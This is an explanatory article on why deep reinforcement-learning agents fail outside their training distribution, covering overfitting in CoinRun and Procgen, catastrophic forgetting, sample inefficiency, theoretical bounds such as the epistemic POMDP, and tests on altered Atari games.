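# Why deep reinforcement-learning agents fail outside their training distribution: overfitting, catastrophic forgetting and sample inefficiency

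## How deep reinforcement learning works and three ways it falls short

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks with many layers, which let the agent work from raw input such as screen pixels. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) describes how researchers have used it to play Atari games, chess and Go, control robots and train large language models.

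An agent that does well in training can still fail when it faces a new game level, when a robot's load changes, or when the goal moves. Three weaknesses contribute to such failures. Agents overfit, meaning they learn features of their training situations that do not hold elsewhere. They also forget earlier behaviour and sometimes lose the ability to learn anything new. Finally, they need a great deal of experience, which limits how many situations they can see in training.

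### The agent and the coin

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built a simple platform game, CoinRun, to study the first of these problems (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, with a single coin at the far right. Between them are obstacles and monsters that kill the character if it collides with them. An episode (one attempt at a level) ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The coin is the only source of reward.

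At each step the environment is in some state, which consists of the positions and speeds of the character, the monsters and the platforms. The agent receives an observation, here a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. A still image does not show speed, so Cobbe and colleagues painted the character's velocity into a corner of the picture. The agent then picks an action, such as a jump or a step to the right. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, this rule is a neural network or follows directly from one.

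The return is the total reward from some moment to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Cobbe and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999. If the coin is worth 10, a coin 100 steps away contributes about 9.05 to the return, and one 500 steps away about 6.06, so quicker routes score higher.

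The value function $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect on average from state $s$ if it follows its policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The agent has to estimate both, and much of the difficulty of deep reinforcement learning comes from this estimation.

### One training cycle

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a compact example of the cycle. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN and tested it on seven Atari games, where it beat earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three. In the coin game, the cycle runs as follows.

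1. The network estimates $Q$ for every available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it acts at random, so that it keeps trying alternatives.
2. The program stores the transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames.
3. The program draws a random batch of stored transitions, 32 in the Atari experiments, and computes a target for each: $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. If the episode ended there, the target is the reward alone.
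4. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between $y$ and the current estimate $Q(s,a)$.

Suppose the network estimates the value of a jump at 6.0 and the value of the best action after landing at 7.0. The jump earned no coin, so the reward is 0 and the target is 0 + 0.999 × 7.0, or 6.993. The update moves the estimate of 6.0 part of the way towards that target. This method, called temporal-difference learning, trains the agent's estimate towards the reward plus its own estimate for the next state.

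The coin's value therefore spreads backwards to earlier states a little at a time. Murphy works through a corridor of three states with a reward of 1 at the end and $\gamma$ = 0.9. After the first episode, only the last state has a value (1). The middle state gets 0.9 after the second episode, and the first state gets 0.81 after the third. This process takes much longer in a level of several hundred steps with one coin at the end, although methods that look several steps ahead speed it up.

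The targets also change during training. Mnih and colleagues point out that they depend on the weights being trained, whereas the labels in ordinary supervised learning are fixed before training begins. A common remedy is to compute the targets with a frozen copy of the network that is updated periodically. Even so, DQN combines three ingredients that, Murphy warns, can together make training unstable: a function approximator such as a neural network, targets built from the agent's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one the agent is learning.

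The last ingredient marks a basic division among algorithms. On-policy methods learn only from actions that the current policy chose, so they need fresh data after each round of updates. Off-policy methods can also learn from data that other policies gathered, including older versions of the agent, and this is what makes a large replay buffer usable. Three algorithms recur throughout the research:

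- DQN is off-policy, learns $Q$ and acts by choosing the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is on-policy and adjusts the policy directly, in restrained steps.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy and trains a policy and a $Q$ function side by side.

PPO and SAC are both actor-critic methods, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a value estimate. PPO uses the critic to reduce noise in the policy's updates, while SAC uses it to guide those updates directly (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026).

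### Contexts and the generalisation gap

The formal model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. One such process describes a single level of CoinRun. To describe the whole game, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a contextual Markov decision process. Each full state is a pair $(s, c)$, where $s$ is the situation within the level and $c$ is the context, which can change the starting state, the physics, the appearance or the reward. The context must stay fixed within an episode, and is drawn from a distribution $p(c)$ for each new one. In CoinRun, the context is the random seed used to generate the level. For a robot, it might be the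 friction of the floor.

Experimenters choose a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. They train the agent on the first set and measure it on the second with no further training, which is what "zero-shot" means. The generalisation gap is the difference in average return:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

where $R(\pi, C)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ over the contexts in $C$. With one network design, Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on 100 levels that scored 99.39 on those levels and 66.58 on new ones, a gap of 32.81. The same design trained on 16,000 levels scored 98.04 and 97.77, a gap of 0.27.

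The gap is easy to misread on its own. Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero, so an agent can have a small gap and still be useless. The gap can also shrink because the training score falls. For an older and smaller network in the same CoinRun experiments, the gap fell by 31 points as the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, but about 10 of those points came from a lower score on the training levels.

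Every generalization gap, even a large one, should be reported with the test return and a random baseline. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 levels of Heist. Like CoinRun, Heist belongs to Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels. The agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones, where random play scored 3.15. They did no measurably better than chance on the unseen levels, although the gap of 3.94 alone suggests partial transfer.

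### New levels and new kinds of level

Cobbe and colleagues drew their training and test levels from the same generator. The test levels had new layouts but followed the same statistical rules, including that the coin lies at the far right. Another kind of test uses contexts that the training distribution could not have produced.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin, which had always been at the right-hand end of the level during training, to random reachable places. Their agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward during training, so nothing in the data favoured one over the other. Going right was a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the correct action during training but isn't what the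 task depends on. Testing on more levels from the original generator could not have exposed this shortcut, because the coin would have been on the right in those too.

The score alone can hide this kind of failure, since a character running right will often bump into the coin. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and better avoidance of monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference.

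Agents do not always fail outside their training distribution. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the moved-coin failure and then varied the training levels. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in it.

Experimenters who control the factors directly can describe the shift more exactly. For a robot trained with floor friction between 0.4 and 0.8 and loads between 1 and 3 kilograms, a test at friction 0.6 with 2 kilograms is interpolation, and a test at friction 0.2 is extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which familiar values appear in an unfamiliar combination. An example is a heavy load on a smooth floor, if the robot trained only with heavy loads on rough floors and light loads on smooth ones.

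### Forgetting, plasticity loss and sample efficiency

The generalisation gap compares two sets of contexts at one moment. Forgetting compares two moments on one task. Let $R_1$ be the average return on task 1. Then

$$\text{forgetting} = R_1(\text{after learning task 1}) - R_1(\text{after learning task 2})$$

Suppose an agent averages 9.0 in the coin game, then trains on a maze game, and averages 3.5 when it returns to the coin game. Its forgetting is the difference, 5.5. A negative number would mean that training on the maze had improved its coin play. Researchers call a sharp loss catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve both games, so an update on a maze image also changes the network's output for coin images. This effect is called interference, and nothing corrects the damage while the agent sees only mazes. Some remedies act on the weights themselves. Elastic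 weight consolidation, for example, discourages changes to weights that mattered for the earlier task.

Plasticity loss is a decline in a trained network's ability to fit new targets. One way to measure it is to train two networks of the same design on the maze game, one fresh and one already trained on other things, with the same amount of experience and number of updates. If the fresh network ends up with the higher return, the difference is a measure of the plasticity the other has lost. This comparison can understate the loss, because earlier training may also have taught the old network something useful about mazes. Plasticity loss and forgetting can occur separately. A network might still play the coin game well but be unable to learn the maze, or it might learn the maze quickly and forget the coin game.

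Sample efficiency is how little interaction with the environment an agent needs to reach a given performance. Researchers either count the steps needed to reach a chosen score or compare scores after a fixed number of steps, as the Atari-100k benchmark does with 100,000. Cobbe and colleagues, who were studying generalisation, gave each of their main CoinRun agents 256 million steps. Kirk and colleagues describe a similar idea, context efficiency, which limits the number of distinct contexts.

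### How the failures connect

Sample inefficiency limits the range of settings in which an agent can train. When each step takes a real robot's time or puts a patient at risk, nobody can collect millions of steps in thousands of different settings. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) study learning from very few contexts partly because enough data from diverse contexts can be impractical to obtain. Developers often train in a simulator instead, which makes steps easier to collect but introduces a shift from the simulator to the real world.

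*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training in a limited number of environments typically produces an overfitted policy, even when they come from the same distribution as the test environments. More training on the same levels does not always help. Keshari's Heist agents scored 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on unseen ones after 8 million steps. In runs of 25 million steps, which also used more parallel copies of the game, the training score was 6.94, but the score on unseen levels was almost unchanged. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues kept the number of steps constant and supplied a new level in every episode, about two million in all, and the gap between training and test scores disappeared. A shortage of levels is therefore a separate problem from a shortage of training steps, since an agent with unlimited levels can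 generalise well to new levels of the same kind but still need hundreds of millions of steps to do so.

The third link is that the agent's behaviour determines what data it gets, which has no close counterpart in supervised learning on a fixed dataset. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if the best-looking action is to move left, the training samples will come mostly from the left-hand side, and if the preference switches to the right, so will the samples. In the coin game, an agent that settles on an upper route stops collecting experience of the lower one. Its estimates for the lower route may then drift through interference, even though the game has not changed, leaving it unprepared for a test level that forces it to go that way. Korkmaz counts this incomplete exploration among the root causes of poor generalisation.

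A replay buffer reduces the problem by mixing data from many past versions of the policy, but its size is finite, so new transitions overwrite old ones. It also lets the agent make more updates per environment step, a number called the replay ratio, and so learn more from the same experience. Murphy describes an Atari agent, BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), that raises the replay ratio to improve sample efficiency and periodically resets some of its network's weights, because the extra updates would otherwise erode its ability to keep learning.

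## What mathematical theory shows about learning from few environments

One of the CoinRun agents scored 99 on its 100 training levels and 67 on new ones. This result does not show whether better training on the same levels could have closed the gap. Theorists address this question by working out how well the best possible agent could do with the same data. Some of their results concern how an agent should act when its training leaves it uncertain about a new environment, and others concern how much data it needs.

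### The zookeeper and the guessing game

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the otters' enclosure unambiguously. During training the robot sees the same few zoos repeatedly and can learn to read all of their maps perfectly. Using the map then earns more reward than peeking, so an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learns to use the map. In a new zoo the robot might read the map correctly only 80% of the time, so peeking would have been the better choice.

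The new zoo's map shows where the otters are, but the robot does not know how to read it, because many ways of reading maps fit the few it has seen. The otters' location is therefore as uncertain to the robot as if it had no reliable map.

To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game of repeated guesses. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and picks one of ten labels. A correct label ends the episode with a reward of 0. After a wrong label, the agent receives a reward of -1 and guesses again about the same picture, up to 20 times. Before training a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures, they filled its replay buffer with every possible guess for every picture, so that poor exploration could not explain a bad result.

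The picture looks the same after a wrong guess, so the DQN agent picks the same label again, and keeps doing so until the episode runs out. Suppose its favourite label is right for 90% of new pictures, and that when it is wrong the other nine labels are equally likely. The expected return then depends heavily on what the agent does after a miss:

| After a wrong first guess | Average wrong guesses in those episodes | Expected return overall |
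|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same label | 20 | −2.0 |
| Pick at random from all ten labels | about 8.8 | −0.88 |
| Eliminate labels one by one | 5 | −0.5 |

An agent that rules out labels it has already tried loses one point for a wrong first guess and an average of four more while searching the remaining nine labels. Its first guess is wrong in a tenth of episodes, so its average score is −0.5.

If the agent labels its training pictures perfectly, all three strategies score 0 in training, so the reward does not favor any of them. In the experiment, the three versions did equally well in training, but the plain DQN agent did worst on new pictures. Ordinary classification does not have this problem because it allows only one guess per picture, and the best guess is always the most likely label.

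### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues make this precise with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process whose full state the agent cannot see. Let $D$ be everything the agent could learn from its training contexts. The agent can combine $D$ with a prior belief about which environments are plausible to form a posterior $P(M \mid D)$, a probability distribution over the environments $M$ that remain possible. Each $M$ is a whole game with all its levels. In the guessing game, each $M$ is a complete rule for labelling pictures, and the rules that fit the training pictures can disagree about new ones.

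The *epistemic POMDP* is the following imaginary task. At the start of every episode, chance picks one environment $M$ from the posterior and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The agent observes the state within $M$ but never $M$ itself. If the true environment really does come from the prior, then for any policy $\pi$

$$J_{M^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\left[J_M(\pi) \mid D\right]$$

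where $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ in $M$, and $M^{\text{po}}$ is the epistemic POMDP. In words, a policy's performance in the imaginary task equals its expected return at test time. The proof takes only a few lines, because both sides average the same returns over the same posterior. The proposition is useful because it lets long-established facts about POMDPs carry over to generalisation.

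One such fact is that the best policy in a POMDP usually needs memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. Elimination uses that evidence. Without memory, the best policy is usually partly random. For the guessing game with no cap and no discounting, Ghosh and colleagues show that a memoryless agent should pick each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. In the example above, the agent would pick the most likely label half the time and each of the others about 5.6% of the time. It would make 2.6 wrong guesses per picture on average, compared with 0.5 for elimination.

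A policy can also be optimal in almost every plausible environment and still be a bad choice. Suppose an agent can either "stay", which always earns 0, or "switch", which earns 1 point per step in environment A and loses 199 in environment B. If A has a 99% probability and B has 1%, "always switch" has a 99% probability of being optimal, but it loses 1 point per step on average. Choosing between the two actions at random loses only half a point.

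Ghosh and colleagues give a second example with two equally likely environments, A and B, and three actions. The first action earns 1 in A and −2 in B, the second earns −2 in A and 1 in B, and the third always earns 0. A memoryless agent should always take the third action, even though it is not the best action in either environment. An agent with memory can do better, since trying the first action once reveals which environment it is in. No method that combines the optimal policies for A and B into a memoryless policy would find the right one, because neither optimal policy ever takes the third action.

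Adding generic randomness to the policy, as many algorithms do, does not solve the problem in general. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is, so it may be very small in a familiar maze and large in an unfamiliar one. Nobody can compute the posterior over, say, all platform games consistent with 200 levels, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it crudely with an ensemble method called LEEP.

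*Beyond Markovian* (2025) extends the idea with a toy example in which an agent must output a given symbol three times in a row within 29 steps. The symbol is 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. An agent given standard training memorised the two training solutions and failed on 2, while an agent trained to treat the answer as uncertain learned to switch strategies and generalised.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) applies the epistemic POMDP to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log of past data. Its simplest case has two slot machines, and the log covers only the first, which pays out half the time. Many offline methods penalise actions missing from the log, and with a large enough penalty the agent plays the first machine forever, however good the second one is. An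 agent trained on the posterior tries the second machine at test time and then keeps to the better one. It loses a little if the second machine is worse but gains a lot if that machine is better.

Ni and colleagues found three obstacles to doing this in realistic tasks: inflated value estimates for untried actions, errors that build up in the learned simulator, and the need for long memory. Their agent still performed about as well as the leading penalty-based methods across 33 datasets and beat the previous best results on seven.

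### Similar environments can still be hard

The epistemic POMDP describes the best use of limited data but not how much data would be enough. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) ask what environments must have in common for an agent to find one good policy for all of them from a reasonable amount of data.

If two environments are similar enough, a policy that does well in one will also do well in the other, but the differences may have to be very small. Malik and colleagues consider episodes of $H$ steps with a total reward between 0 and 1. Let $\xi_r$ be the largest difference between two environments in the reward for any one action, and $\xi_{tr}$ the largest difference in their transition probabilities. By a classical result, the Simulation Lemma, any policy's returns in the two environments differ by at most $\xi_r H + \xi_{tr}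 H$. With 100 steps, identical transitions and reward differences of at most 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, so a policy will do almost equally well in both. With reward differences of up to 0.01, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because returns already lie between 0 and 1.

Malik and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. Their condition of *Weak Proximity* holds if

- the environments share the same states and actions, with rewards and transitions that differ by at most $\xi_r$ and $\xi_{tr}$, and
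- a single policy comes within $\alpha$ of the best possible return in every environment, starting from the initial state.

This is not enough. The counterexample is a family of environments with identical, deterministic transitions, reward differences of order $1/H$ and a shared policy that is exactly optimal from the start. Each environment is also easy to solve by itself. The agent can sample environments without using up queries and can query any state, so exploration is no obstacle. Yet any algorithm needs on the order of $\min(|\mathcal{A}|^H, 2^d)$ queries to get within 1/4 of the best linear policy's average return with probability at least 1/2, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action.

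The environments in the proof are trees, in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 50 steps there are $2^{50}$ paths, or about $10^{15}$. The small reward differences are enough to hide the shared policy among these paths, and solving environments one at a time does not reveal it. Learning a representation of the states does not avoid this problem, because finding the representation would be just as hard in the worst case.

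*Strong Proximity* differs from Weak Proximity only in requiring the shared policy to be near-optimal from every state, including states it would never reach by itself. In a maze with fixed corridors and prizes that vary between versions, Weak Proximity means that one route from the entrance does well in every version. After a wrong turn, however, the best continuation may differ between versions. The turn can then look attractive on average, because every version has some good way to continue, even though no single continuation is good in all of them. Strong Proximity rules this out because the shared policy must be near-optimal in every version even after a wrong turn.

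The algorithm that Malik and colleagues propose exploits the stronger condition. At each step it samples $n$ environments, tries every action, estimates the best return achievable afterwards, averages over the environments and keeps the action with the highest average. The required number is

$$n = \frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2H|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error, apart from terms for imperfect sharing and estimation, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. For 50 steps, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 2 million sampled environments per step. That is much better than $10^{15}$ queries, but hardly few. The guarantee also requires all the environments to share deterministic transitions, and Malik and colleagues themselves call this a toy setting. The exact dividing line between tractable and intractable families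 lies somewhere between their two conditions, and they leave it open.

### When pre-training helps

In Malik's hard case, one policy works in every environment, but often no such policy exists. If half of all environments reward the left door and half the right door, and nothing visible distinguishes them, any fixed choice earns on average half of what an informed agent would. More training environments do not change this. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) generalize the point in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*. Without practice in the test environment, an agent can hope to match the policy with the best average across environments, but in general it cannot match the best policy for the particular environment it lands in. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts the average as its goal for the same reason.

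For this more modest goal, Ye and colleagues prove a guarantee similar to those in supervised learning. For a smooth policy with $d$ adjustable parameters, roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ training environments are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound is very loose in practice. By this bound, a network with a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would need about 100 million levels, whereas the CoinRun agent described earlier nearly closed its generalisation gap with 16,000. The two results use somewhat different measures, but the difference is too small to explain a factor of several thousand.

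If the agent can keep learning in the test environment, pre-training can help it learn faster. Ye and colleagues measure this by regret, the total return lost over $K$ test episodes compared with the best policy for that environment. They first show that, for some sets of environments, even perfect knowledge of how often each one occurs cannot reduce regret below one sixteenth of the regret of an agent without that knowledge, once $K$ is large enough. This is because the agent's experience of the test environment keeps growing and eventually matters more than the fixed knowledge from pre-training.

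The benefit can be large over a limited number of episodes. During pre-training, Ye and colleagues' algorithm collects a small set of policies that includes a good one for almost every environment. At test time it runs the most promising policy and discards it if the measured return does not match the prediction. This is the elimination strategy from the guessing game, applied to whole policies. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{C K}$, where $C$ is the smallest number of environments whose combined probability is at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{K}$.

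Without pre-training, the usual bound is of order $\sqrt{SAHK}$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions. With 10,000 states, 4 actions, 100 steps per episode and 10,000 episodes worth at most 1 point each, this bound is 200,000, which is uninformative because only 10,000 points are available. If 25 environments cover nearly all cases, the bound with pre-training is 500, or 0.05 per episode, again ignoring constants and logarithms. So pre-training provably helps when a few kinds of environment dominate, but the theorem requires sampling about $CK$ environments beforehand, which is 250,000 in this example.

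### The cost of one unstructured environment

Even a single environment can require an enormous amount of data if it has no structure to exploit. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied an agent with access to a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. To estimate the optimal value of every action to within $\varepsilon$, the agent needs a number of samples of order

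$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

times a logarithmic factor. This is a minimax rate, meaning that it describes the best algorithm on the hardest environment of a given size. With 10,000 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, it gives $40{,}000 \times 10^6$, or $4 \times 10^{10}$ transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The tolerated error is 1% of the largest possible return, which is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

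The factor $SA$ appears because experience in one state of an unstructured environment can be useless in another. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related lower bound with an environment made of $S/2$ separate two-state problems. Each episode takes place in only one of them, so the agent must learn each one separately.

The sample count grows with the cube of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because actions have long-term consequences. A cruder analysis multiplies the largest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$, by the number of steps over which errors build up, also about $1/(1-\gamma)$. The sample count depends on the square of this product, which gives a fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Azar and colleagues removed one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ by tracking the variance of the return, which cannot be large at every step. For the lower bound, they built environments whose states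 tend to lead back to themselves, so a small error in one transition probability affects the value many times.

It took some years to establish the rate in full. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) reviews the ranges of $\varepsilon$ for which successive proofs hold. A 2013 guarantee by Azar and colleagues for near-optimal policies covers only $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1 in the example above, and a 2020 proof extends this to 10. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) covers the entire range. Zurek and Chen also point out gaps in the 2013 proof of the lower bound and give a new proof for agents that fix in advance how many times to sample each action.

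Zurek and Chen's bounds match up to constant factors, but those factors are large. In the example, their formulas guarantee at least a 95% chance of success with about $9 \times 10^{14}$ samples and show that about 7 million are necessary in the worst case. The figure of $4 \times 10^{10}$ is therefore best read as an illustration of how the number of samples needed grows. If $\gamma$ rises to 0.999, as in CoinRun, the figure becomes a thousand times larger for the same $\varepsilon$, or ten times larger if $\varepsilon$ stays at 1% of the maximum return.

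Agents that work from images cannot learn about each state separately, because they would need too many samples. The rate amounts to a million samples for every pair of state and action, so the 256 million steps of a CoinRun agent would cover only 256 pairs. There are about $10^{29{,}592}$ possible colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Most of them never occur, but the agent will rarely see exactly the same one twice. A table with a separate entry for each state would also have no data for any state of a new level.

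Agents therefore have to share parameters across states, so that what they learn from one image carries over to similar ones. This makes learning from pixels feasible, but it also makes an agent's behavior in new levels depend on which images its network represents as similar, and new learning can disrupt earlier estimates.

### From worst cases to real tasks

A worst-case theorem proves that some hard environment exists, but not how common such environments are. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) compared theoretical bounds with the performance of deep reinforcement learning in 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, for which they could compute the bounds exactly. Earlier bounds did not correlate well with where deep reinforcement learning succeeded. A better predictor was whether an agent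 could act optimally by estimating the return of purely random play after each action and choosing the action with the highest estimate. PPO and DQN tended to succeed in environments where this worked. Many benchmark games are apparently easy in this sense, which the size of the state space does not capture.

Another way to get useful guarantees is to check one finished policy, which takes far less data than searching for the best one. By Hoeffding's inequality, one episode on each of about 600 fresh levels is enough to give a lower bound on a policy's average return, to within 5% of the reward range, with 95% confidence. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, develop a bound of this general kind for policies that perform many tasks. They combine a lower confidence limit for each sampled task with a second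 step that accounts for having sampled only some of the tasks. They found the guarantees informative at realistic sample sizes.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly bounds the generalization error of language models that learn from automatically checked answers. It separates the error due to a limited number of prompts from the error due to a limited number of answers per prompt. The bound depends on the model's compressed size in bits, which can be far smaller than its parameter count suggests.

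Ye and Schnitzer prove their guarantees for test environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments. Any result for a shifted distribution requires an assumption about how environments vary, and the most common one is smoothness. Chapman and colleagues, for example, assume that rewards and dynamics change gradually with the context. They make a linear approximation of both around a training context and use it to generate artificial experience for nearby contexts, such as a slightly heavier load.

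*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that any policy's return differs between two tasks by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Then a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on some training task is within $\varepsilon + 2Ld$ of the best on a test task at distance $d$. A larger model can reduce $\varepsilon$, but only training tasks closer to the test task can reduce $d$. The paper notes that the assumption can fail when tasks differ by abrupt structural changes. In CoinRun, for example, a policy that only runs to the right gets full reward when the coin is in the agent's path and none when the coin is on a ledge just above it.

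## Testing trained agents on unseen levels and altered games

The direct way to find out what a particular trained network has learned is to freeze it and run it on something new. Theory only gives limits on what any agent can learn from a few environments. The most common benchmarks in early deep reinforcement learning did not test agents on anything new. Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on each Atari game and scored it on the same game, as did most later research on the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard suite of Atari 2600 games.

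### From mazes to Procgen

Several groups broke with this habit in 2018, and Cobbe and colleagues review their work in the CoinRun paper. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained in randomly generated grid mazes had a high capacity to memorise those mazes. Two common safeguards, random starts and sticky actions (where the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one), often failed to prevent this. Both only add noise to a maze the agent already knows. Farebrother and colleagues tested agents on the alternative game modes built into Atari 2600 games. Another group split the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into training and test sets, but allowed agents a million steps of practice on the test levels. Sonic also has few levels, so agents struggled to generalise at all and progress was hard to measure.

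CoinRun solved the problem of getting enough levels by generating them from random seeds. The stronger of the two networks that Cobbe and colleagues tested nearly closed the gap between its training and test performance with 16,000 training levels. The older, smaller network, which DQN had used on Atari, overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels and still noticeably with 16,000. These numbers surprised researchers because earlier studies of transfer had used far fewer training levels. In a harder variant with several coins scattered over larger levels, agents trained for two billion steps still overfitted with up to about 4,000 training levels.

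One game is a narrow basis for general conclusions, so *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. A generator controls each game's layouts and artwork, and where and when objects appear. All the games use 64-by-64-pixel colour images and the same 15 actions, so one training program works for the whole suite. The games need little memory or clever exploration, so it is easier to attribute a low test score to poor generalisation.

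For each game, Cobbe and colleagues made training sets ranging from 100 to 100,000 levels, trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on each set, and tested them on the full range of levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. Each run took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so the suite's standard test uses only 500 training levels, or 200 in an easier version that needs 25 million steps. In some games the gap at 500 levels was small only because the agents also did badly in training.

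In many Procgen games, training return unexpectedly rose with the number of training levels once the set was large enough. In ordinary supervised learning, training accuracy usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Levels vary widely in difficulty, and an agent learns little from a hard level on which it gets no reward. A larger set contains more levels of intermediate difficulty, where the agent can learn general skills, such as timing a jump, that also earn reward on harder levels. An agent trained on 100 levels can instead learn a separate solution for each level it solves, and those solutions do not help with the rest. More levels can therefore improve generalisation within the training set as well as to unseen levels.

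Another experiment imitated the way researchers usually train agents on Atari. Every episode began on the same first level, success took the agent to the same second level, and any failure ended the episode. Agents rarely got past the 20th level, but in most games they became competent at the first several, and their training curves appeared to show steady progress. When Cobbe and colleagues then put the levels in random order, the agents' scores collapsed, which showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general. Procgen's transitions are deterministic, so an agent that always meets the same levels in the same order can succeed by memorising sequences of actions. An agent's score on a fixed game can therefore rise through either skill or memorisation.

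### Making Atari games easier

An agent may do worse on new material because the material is harder, rather than because the agent learned the wrong thing. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) say in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that Farebrother's tests of DQN had this problem because they used more complex versions of its training games. Blüml and colleagues instead altered Atari games in ways that should make them easier, or at least no harder, for a person. Greater difficulty cannot explain an agent's failure in a road-crossing game where the cars stand still.

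The source code of the original games is proprietary, so their tool, HackAtari, edits the console's memory while the game runs. In Pong, for example, one memory cell holds the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is travelling towards the agent. While the speed is positive, the tool keeps overwriting the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent has returned the ball. The rest of the game runs as usual. HackAtari contains more than 224 variations of 33 games, including changes of colour, removed enemies and stationary obstacles. Memory edits can change only what the original program stores. *JAXtari* (2026) instead rewrites Atari-style games in modern code that researchers can edit directly.

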